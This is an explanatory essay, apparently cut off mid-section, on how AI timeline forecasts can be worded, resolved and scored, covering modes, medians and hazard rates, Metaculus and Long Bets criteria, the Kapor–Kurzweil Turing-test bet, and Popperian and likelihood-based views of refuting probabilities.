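# Scoring AI timeline forecasts so that they can be shown wrong

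## What an AI timeline forecast claims

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a set of probabilities over dates, for the arrival of some level of artificial intelligence. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though forecasters define it differently and some do not define it at all. Survey researchers, forecasting panels, small research groups and the heads of AI companies all publish such forecasts. The arrival date determines how much time governments and developers have to deal with the dangers. But a forecast is only worth planning around if some evidence could, at least in principle, show it to be wrong, and it is hard to say what evidence would do that.

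Suppose a hypothetical forecaster, Nora, says in December 2026 that there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, that is consistent with her forecast, because she gave even odds to its arriving within those four years. If 2028 ends without AGI, two years remain, and she never said how much of her 50% she assigned to them. At the end of 2030 she can accept either outcome, because she called them equally likely. If there is still no AGI by 2045, most people would feel that she had misjudged something, but her forecast covered only the years to 2030. She may have thought AGI was nearly certain by 2045, or that it would come either soon or not for a century, and her forecast is consistent with both views.

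Nora could fix part of this problem by saying more, but the rest would remain however much she said.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest AI timeline forecast is a single date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objected that Benaich gave no definition with it. A reader also cannot tell from a date alone how sure the forecaster is, or whether the year is the most likely one or a midpoint.

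The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen arbitrarily late, so most forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mode before the median.

Confusing the two has already led to misleading news coverage. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the group kept 2027 because it was still his modal year. When the group later published new numbers, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Other newspapers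 compared the old mode with the date that the group's model produces when every input takes its median value. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes both comparisons. Kokotajlo had moved his date later, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

An interval gives two dates and the probability that arrival falls between them. An 80% interval usually starts at the date by which arrival has a 10% chance of having happened and ends at the date by which it has a 90% chance, so there is a 20% chance that arrival falls outside the interval.

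The fullest form is the cumulative probability, F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date t. It never falls as t increases. Readers can calculate the mode, the median and any interval from the whole curve. Hardly anyone states a whole curve, though, so researchers usually build one from a few points. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the 2,778 AI researchers gave the chance of a milestone within fixed numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

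A survey can ask when a milestone will reach a given probability, or how probable it is by a given date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the two questions produce different forecasts, though they should produce the same one. For "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. But when asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. The wording of the question therefore moved the median date by about two decades.

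Many forecasts also carry a condition. In one type the forecaster gives dates on the assumption that the event happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey of this kind from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Given that this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "AGI by 2050" is therefore not an even bet for these experts. The chance is nearer 80% × 50%, or 40%, and the unconditional chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, since it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

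In the other type, the forecaster assumes that nothing disrupts or slows progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, states its main result for a world in which science "continues undisrupted". The AI Futures Project made its August 2026 forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also call for an industry-wide pause. If the companies agreed to one, the condition would fail, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

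### One forecast in numbers

Suppose Nora writes out everything she believes about the arrival date:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% | 15% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% | 14% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% | about 10% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 80% | about 4% |
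| 2046–2100 | 10% | 90% | about 1% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | | |

Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2030. The headline "expert predicts AGI in 2027" would name a year that she gives an 80% chance of passing without AGI. A headline with "2030" instead would lead readers to think her probability is concentrated around that year, but she gives 2030 less probability than any of the three years before it. Her 80% interval, from the middle of 2027 to 2100, reflects her uncertainty but doesn't show that half of her probability is in the first four years. She has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Even without "never", averages of these forecasts can be very misleading. The 2023 survey asked when there would be a 50% chance of every occupation being automated, and Adamczewski found that the median answer was 70 years away and the mean about 784,000 years.

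The last column gives the hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For 2030 Nora divides the 8 points she puts on that year by the 58 points still left when it begins, which makes about 14%. (For the longer periods the table shows the constant yearly hazard that would give the same total.) Hazards and cumulative probability are two ways of writing the same belief. The chance of getting through several years without the event is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

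1 − F(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

Forecasters who agree on "50% by 2030" can still disagree about the hazard in each year. Nora's colleague Ivo also says 50% by 2030, but he thinks the hazard is the same every year. That makes it about 16%, since 0.84⁴ is roughly one half. If 2030 ends without AGI, Ivo gives it a 58% chance of arriving in the next five years, while Nora gives it 40%. Today, Ivo sees only about a 4% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2045, and Nora sees a 20% chance. Reaching the end of 2045 without AGI would therefore surprise Ivo much more than Nora, even though they gave the same probability for 2030.

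Nora's last row also matters to forecasters. If F(t) levels off below 100%, the gap is the probability of "never", and someone who gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date. Fitting curves to survey answers can remove this possibility unnoticed. Earlier analysts of the AI Impacts data fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves, to each respondent's three points. Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, even if the respondent thought AGI might never arrive.

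Real forecasts have much the same shape as Nora's. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, describes the distribution that Kokotajlo then held for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord, a philosopher, split it by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. Told "4 years", he argues, almost anyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years". He also expects 2027 itself to bring trouble, because so many people heard of that scenario as a sharp prediction, and when a named year goes by quietly they may write off everyone who mentioned it. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.)

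### What stands in the way of a test

A full table like Nora's removes the ambiguity about what she believes. Four obstacles to testing it remain.

The event being forecast is vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below and plan for, though once inside it they cannot say at which step they entered. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems count as AGI. Two people can see the same developments and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Any fix has to come from how the forecaster words the question.

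The arrival of AGI also happens at most once. People usually judge probabilities by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she said 70%. With a single case, the frequency is either 0% or 100%, so no forecaster who said 50% can match it.

Checking a forecast can also take decades or centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put a quarter of their conditional probability after 2065. The original analysis of the 2023 survey put the 80% point at 2110 for machines that can do every task and at 2843 for machines that can do every occupation, and none of the respondents will be alive at either date to answer for their forecasts.

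The last obstacle is logical, so better wording or more patience would not remove it. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 excludes no outcome, and Nora gives some chance to every row of her table, including "never". The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must forbid something, and on a strict reading her forecast does not. Still, forecasters sometimes treat an unlikely result as evidence against their model. In August 2026 the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from estimates by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. They listed hypotheses for why the model was wrong, although they could have kept it and called the result a one-in-twenty-five event.

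### How far current forecasts differ

Forecasts made or published in 2026 lie decades apart. Two of them are available only second-hand. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports the latest AI Impacts survey. The survey collected usable answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 to 65% in late November 2026. The Inc. Russia article does not define AGI, and "by 2028" may or may not include 2028.

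| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Legg, in Inc. Russia | November 2026 | AGI, undefined | 65% by 2028 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over the world if its goals went wrong, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
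| Experts of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
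| The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

Some of this spread comes from definitions, as the last two rows show. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the survey gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years later, and according to Portfolio the researchers who ran it are not sure why. A journalist could quote either date and report the survey correctly.

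Definitions explain much less of the gap between Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If anything, the group's definition is stricter, since it uses top experts rather than the 90th percentile as the standard and covers virtually all tasks rather than 90% of them. The panel's extra conditions on price, commercial release and majority agreement might add a few years. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the METR estimates, and did not assume that there would be no slowdown. Even so, the two groups disagree about how soon such AI will arrive, and not only about how to define it. The panel's conditional figures come to roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while every member of Lifland's group gives at least 35% before 2028.

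The disagreement is also partly about which evidence counts. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that short-timeline forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He wrote that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario projects.

The forecast from Lifland's group can be checked early. All its members say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If 2027 ends with no such system and no deliberate slowdown, something they all called unlikely will have happened. The same outcome might give the panel's experts no reason to change their forecasts, because they put most of their probability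 after 2039.

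## Writing a question that reality can settle

Lifland's group expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. This forecast is hard to check because the definition depends on which an AI company would prefer if it had to choose between automated researchers and people. Companies will probably keep using both, so nobody will see one make that choice. No scoring rule can help when the event is defined this loosely. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the conditions that determine a question's answer.

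### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts had a check for vague questions by the 1970s. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) advise interviewers to imagine a clairvoyant before they ask an expert for probabilities. A quantity is well defined if the clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking what the interviewer meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" is not well defined, because the clairvoyant would need to know what kind of wheat, how much of it, on which day, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. An example of a well-defined quantity is the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago Commodity Exchange on June 30, 1980.

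Ronald Howard described the same test in *Decision Analysis* (1988), imagining a person with access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. In his later teaching, this clairvoyant knew every fact, past and future, but had no judgment. The lack of judgment makes the test hard for AI forecasts to pass. A clairvoyant could recite every benchmark score and every sale of AI software in 2030 but could not judge whether they amount to general intelligence, so Nora's "AGI by the end of 2030" fails the test.

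A question can pass the test and still be impossible to settle in practice, because the clairvoyant knows things that no human scorer will ever find out.

### Every task and every occupation

In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and even a clairvoyant would need nearly every part of that phrase clarified. It is unclear whether one obscure craft that machines still can't master would be enough to postpone HLMI. "Human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "more cheaply" may or may not include the cost of developing the machine.

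*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. For a separate list of 39 narrower tasks, it defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This sensibly keeps delays by customers and regulators out of the forecast. But if no lab tries, the answer depends on what would have happened if one had, which a clairvoyant who knows only actual events could not tell us.

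The same surveys included a question about when every occupation could be automated, or "full automation of labour". The two dates are 56 years apart in the latest survey, and they were also far apart in earlier ones. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In the first survey, from 2016, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that full automation was 122 years away.

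*Thousands of AI Authors* offers several explanations, none of them confirmed. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or forgotten that the question was about feasibility.

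Whatever the cause, the gap would undermine any attempt to score the survey. Suppose machines become able to do all human work in 2050. The survey's HLMI median would be three years too early and its full-automation median 66 years too late.

### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, tried to avoid phrases like "every task" by listing specific tests. Its best-known AI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, later got a more modest title that refers to "weakly general AI". A second question, about the "first general AI system", has harder tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, copies the second question and its criteria.

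| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a large question-and-answer dataset |
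| Maths or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions |
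| Human standard | A typical college-educated person can easily do all four | At least some people can do each |

In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy.

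A clairvoyant could judge most of these clauses, such as a score of 90%, without asking what they mean, but a few are too vague. The first question requires a system to pass its Turing test "reliably" but gives no number of attempts. The second question avoids this problem by accepting a single demonstration, but it doesn't specify how well the model Ferrari has to be assembled.

The clause about SAT exams has the opposite problem. A clairvoyant could count the exams in a system's training data, but hardly anyone else could, because AI companies rarely publish that data. Training data taken from much of the web probably includes more than ten, so the clause, if read literally, could rule out most of today's language models however good they are at maths.

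Both questions also require a single "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain how it solved an exam problem. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs. *None of these indicators actually imply*, a forum comment on the first question, argues that the clause is too weak. A developer could further train an existing language model on SAT maths, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting single network would meet the clause, but the extra training would probably have made it worse at dissimilar tasks.

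Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers, who have an obvious interest in making one. If people dispute the claim on the first question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. On the second, a vote by the same sort of committee is enough to resolve the question, so three people could settle it without any demonstration. For both questions, the official arrival date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster could therefore spend months predicting an event that, according to the eventual ruling, had already happened.

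### How criteria stop working

A question that is clear when it is written can become unanswerable later. Metaculus's question about the date of "weakly general AI" has four criteria, one of which is based on the silver prize of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. The contest last took place in 2019, and no program ever won the silver prize. Metaculus's administrators then had to work out from old transcripts what the judges would have asked. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The date may therefore depend on how a few administrators reconstruct the contest.

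The Winograd criterion failed in another way. Its designers wanted a test that would show real understanding because programs could not pass it using statistics from large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better on it than anyone had anticipated. A scorer can still look up a program's score, but it no longer shows what the question's author wanted to know.

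Thresholds also depend on the quality of the test. If more than a tenth of the problems in a programming benchmark have faulty answer keys, even a perfect programmer would fall short of a 90% threshold. And once systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark can't distinguish a good system from a much better one, so its scores are a poor basis for forecasts of further progress.

Forecasters may not know how to settle their own questions, even when the forecast covers only a year and they score it in good faith. In January 2026, the writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the writer decided that the prediction had failed. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that the result was more ambiguous on a closer look.

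### Bets as contracts

People who bet on a forecast have a reason to argue about definitions beforehand. The Long Bets Foundation, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started in 2002, was meant to use this incentive to improve public prediction. As Wired described the idea, a sceptic could challenge anyone who made a grand claim to bet on it, and the foundation would keep the terms public until the bet was settled.

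In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the first bet on the Long Bets site, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stakes go to a charity the winner has named. Turing had not specified how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so the two men needed several pages of rules, which appear in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002).

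Under these rules, three judges each spend two hours chatting with each of four candidates, a computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges then label every candidate human or machine and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people. The rules define "human" to exclude anyone with a neural implant or genetic enhancement. A committee picks the judges and settles the details. Kapor and Kurzweil each appoint one member, and those two choose a third with a "middle ground" view.

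Even here, a clairvoyant would have to ask how many trials the machine must pass to win, because the rules don't say. The number matters because, ties aside, only the top two of the four candidates satisfy the ranking condition, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would still fail some trials by bad luck. Each session has at least three trials. The rules also let Kurzweil call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, which would give a borderline machine more chances to pass by luck.

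The bet's careful terms proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of a contest claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains that the contest used a different test from the one in the bet, and that Kurzweil, who stood to gain from the claim, found the chatbot lacking. He expected many dubious claims before a real one.

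A more serious claim came from UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, which reports that judges picked the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human 56% of the time when it had suitable instructions, so they could not reliably tell it from a person. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and the bet requires two hours. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did slightly better in the same study than the far more capable GPT-4o (23% against 21%), which suggests that a short chat tests manner at least as much as intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a system able to fool ordinary people might not fool a trained judge.

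The bet is still open, and forecasters have favoured Kurzweil. They gave him a 60% chance in July 2025 on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, and an 85% chance in October 2025 on a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020). The 85% is odd given the forecasts on another Metaculus question at the same time, which asked when AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median forecast was May 2029, but forecasters put a quarter of their probability after October 2033, so they gave well under 85% to a pass by the end of 2029. The two questions may have attracted different people, but some of the difference probably comes from their detailed rules, which a reader who saw only the words "Turing test" would miss.

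Matthew Barnett, who wrote that first Metaculus question, also joined Tamay Besiroglu in a bet against people who expected AGI soon. The pair would win if no more than one of a list of milestones happened by the end of 2025. The list included benchmark scores, a robot that could unload a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything, and Tesla cars that made fewer than one "major mistake" per 100,000 miles. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the pair wrote that they would very probably lose unless something strange happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He accepted that his timelines had been too long. Because a milestone that nobody measured would have counted in his favour, a less candid bettor could have hoped for the benchmarks to fall out of use.

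### What a bet reveals about belief

Long-term bets are a poor way to find out what people really think. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, for example, lasts 27 years at even odds. If the stakes earn nothing in the meantime, someone who is 90% sure of winning such a bet expects to turn each dollar into $1.80, a return of about 2.2% a year. At 60% confidence the return is 0.7%. Most people could do better with a savings account, so we learn little about their beliefs when they refuse to bet. When the winnings go to charity, the motive for betting is mostly reputation. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern observes that the Long Bets site never really caught on and recommends winding it down. Its great success was Warren Buffett's wager that the S&P 500 index would outperform hedge funds, which the loser conceded in 2017, before the deadline. That bet was about share prices, which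 need about as little clarification as any quantity does.

Bets on catastrophe have a further problem, because nobody can collect after the end of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this by paying first. In 2017 he made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to wipe out humanity. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030.

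It would be natural to conclude that Colburn gives human extinction at least a 50% chance. But for him the deal is also a loan, and that changes the sum. Let p be his probability that the world ends and r the highest yearly interest rate above inflation at which he would have borrowed anyway. Over about four years, the deal is worth taking if

p > 1 − (1 + r)⁴ / 2

If r is zero, p has to be above 50%. At 10% interest, p only has to be above 27%, and at 19% Colburn could take the money without expecting the world to end at all. The risk to Caplan that Colburn won't repay makes the bet even harder to interpret.

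Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks people with such beliefs should. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 10% and would have to repay the debt in nine cases out of ten. Even people who are certain might sensibly turn down Caplan's offer, because they could get ordinary loans at lower interest and wouldn't have to repay those after the apocalypse either.

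### Strict criteria or a panel of judges

Caplan's wording is clear enough that a clairvoyant could settle the bet. But if AI seized control of every government in 2029 and left some people alive, Colburn would still owe him $500. This is the usual weakness of strict criteria, which may not be met even when the event that matters has happened, and may be met when it hasn't. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the harder of the two Metaculus questions resolving for a system that isn't really AGI, though with only seven traders the number doesn't mean much. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which brings back the judgment that the lists of tests were supposed to replace.

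Some questions rely on judges from the start. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required the agreement of "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Many of them work for companies that would profit if weak AGI were announced.

The Forecasting Research Institute combines a panel with a written standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The institute's definition answers both questions by specifying 90% of non-physical tasks and a 90th-percentile professional. Because no one is going to test AI on nearly every task in nearly every office job, most of the panel has to agree that the standard has been met. A clairvoyant could count the panel's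 votes, so the question passes, but forecasters have to predict how future panelists will judge AI as well as what it will be able to do.

Those opinions may drift, as they have with the Turing test. The test began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but after language models did well on it, Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, said that the real issue was no longer raw brainpower. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes the test as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. Bergen may well be right about what the test measures. But if experts raise their idea of intelligence each time a machine reaches it, a panel could vote "not yet" indefinitely, and forecasters with long timelines would look better than they deserve. Opinions could also drift the other way if years of advertising make "AGI" an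 ordinary name for a product.

For a forecast about the next year or two, I think strict criteria are clearly better, since the tests will probably still exist and mean roughly what they do now. Hardly any current benchmark will survive twenty years, so someone will have to interpret a question that runs that long. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules limit that interpretation. The passing marks are fixed, and while both men are available, they can change the rules only if they both agree and the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. Kapor would therefore still lose if a machine passed in 2029 and he then decided that the test had never measured intelligence.

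## Whether a probability can be refuted

Kapor made a flat prediction that no computer will pass his test by 2029, so one machine that passes will prove him wrong. Most timeline forecasters give probabilities instead. Even perfect resolution criteria then settle only whether the event happened, and people can still disagree about whether the forecaster was wrong. A sceptic might argue that the forecaster can never be wrong:

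1. A claim is falsifiable only if some possible observation would contradict it.
2. "There is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027" does not contradict AGI's arriving by then, and it does not contradict AGI's failing to arrive.
3. The question can turn out in only those two ways.
4. So the forecast is unfalsifiable.

The argument is valid, but evidence may not have to contradict a forecast in order to count against it.

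### Popper's rule about accidents

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) accepted this argument, although it threatened his whole theory of science. Suppose someone says a coin is fair, and it then lands heads on every toss. In practice we would drop the claim, but the tosses never contradict it, because a fair coin has some chance, however tiny, of landing heads any finite number of times in a row. More data would not help, because a defender of the claim could describe any number of strange runs as one rare stretch of an even longer sequence.

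Popper also showed what happens if we never rule out an improbable explanation. Someone could claim that there is no law of gravity and that particles move at random. Random motion has a minute chance of imitating gravity for a while, but a universe that lasts long enough is almost certain to have such a period, and we might be living in one. Popper dismissed this story as metaphysics because it could be used to explain any regularity.

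His solution was to adopt a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. For example, all the molecules in a small volume of gas might, by chance, briefly gather in one part of it. A physicist who saw this once could not repeat it, so she could not tell whether it had happened or her instruments had failed. If she could produce it at will, she would have to reject the theory that made it so improbable.

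Popper's rule works well for gases, but AGI arrives at most once, and the rule doesn't apply to a surprise that nobody can repeat. At best, it would apply to a forecaster who kept missing in the same direction across many questions. Popper also took probabilities to be frequencies in long random sequences, and he thought comparing a frequency with a degree of belief was nonsense. Nora's numbers are degrees of belief, so he might have said his rule wasn't meant for them.

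### Cournot's principle and the choice of a cutoff

An older principle, now named after the French mathematician Antoine Cournot, does not require repeated trials. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) states it as the practical certainty that an event with very small probability will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. The mathematician Paul Lévy thought it was the only bridge between probability and reality.

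*Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the principle. Under the weak version, very improbable events happen very rarely in repeated trials. Under the strong version, which Andrei Kolmogorov adopted, we can be practically certain that a very improbable event will not happen in a single trial. If the strong version is right, one outcome can refute a forecaster who called it extremely improbable.

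The obvious objection is that every outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, yet some sequence always occurs, so the strong version, read literally, would rule out every possible outcome. Dates raise the same problem. Nora gives 2028 a 12% chance, or about 1 in 3,000 for each day. If AGI arrives on May 9, 2028, she will have given that day a tiny probability, but nobody will count that against her. The usual remedy is to apply the principle only to an event singled out in advance, and *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* includes this condition in its statement of the principle.

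Somebody still has to choose the event and decide how improbable it must be to count as a refutation. Popper thought physicists could mostly avoid choosing an exact cutoff, because a gas contains so many molecules that changing the cutoff by a factor of ten or more hardly alters which measurements refute the theory. The choice can't be avoided this way for a forecast of a single event.

In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a "falsifying rule" for probability statements, which Popper called a most important contribution. The basic idea, which Genin's *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) traces to Gillies and the statistician R. A. Fisher, is to pick an event that would be highly improbable if the hypothesis were true and treat its occurrence as a refutation. But many events are equally improbable. Nora's table gives a 10% chance each to arrival in 2029, arrival between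 2046 and 2100, and no arrival before 2101. A critic whose cutoff was 10% could choose any of the three, and two critics who chose differently could disagree about whether the same outcome had refuted her. Genin notes that such rival conventions can conflict on every possible sample.

Counting the least likely outcomes as refutations does not help, because which outcomes are least likely depends on how one divides up time. Year by year, Nora's least likely dates are the distant ones. But a critic could just as well use tenfold bands, such as 10 to 100 years away or a hundredth to a tenth of a year away. Suppose Nora spreads her 20% for 2027 evenly over the year. She then gives close to 20% to the first band and less than 2% to the second, which runs from early January to early February 2027, so a very early arrival would refute her instead of a late one.

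The cutoff is also a convention. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the November speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so a statistician would reject the model at the customary 5% cutoff but not at 1%.

Genin responds by distinguishing whether a hypothesis is falsifiable from whether particular data have falsified it. "This coin is fair" is falsifiable in his sense. For any error rate we set, there is a test that wrongly rejects a fair coin no more often than that, and its chance of detecting a biased coin approaches certainty as the number of tosses grows. He proves that the same hypotheses are falsifiable under several such definitions, from permissive to strict. So people can agree that a claim is testable without agreeing on a cutoff. But the proof relies on samples that can grow, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive can be checked against only one arrival.

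### Comparing two forecasters

Nora gives AGI a 10% chance of not arriving this century and no higher chance of arriving in 2029, yet only the first outcome would embarrass her. This is probably because few people would have given 2029 a much higher probability than she did, while many would give far more than 10% to AGI not arriving this century. On this view, an improbable outcome counts against a forecaster only if someone else thought it more likely.

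The philosopher Ian Hacking called this idea the law of likelihood, and the statistician Richard Royall later built an account of evidence on it. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the first made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio for B over A = (probability B gave to what happened) ÷ (probability A gave to what happened)

The word "likelihood" can mislead here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* points out that people speak of the likelihood of a hypothesis when they mean how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence.

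Suppose forecaster A gives some event a 10% chance and forecaster B gives it 60%. The event happens. The ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 in favour of B. To find out whom to believe, multiply this by the odds from before:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

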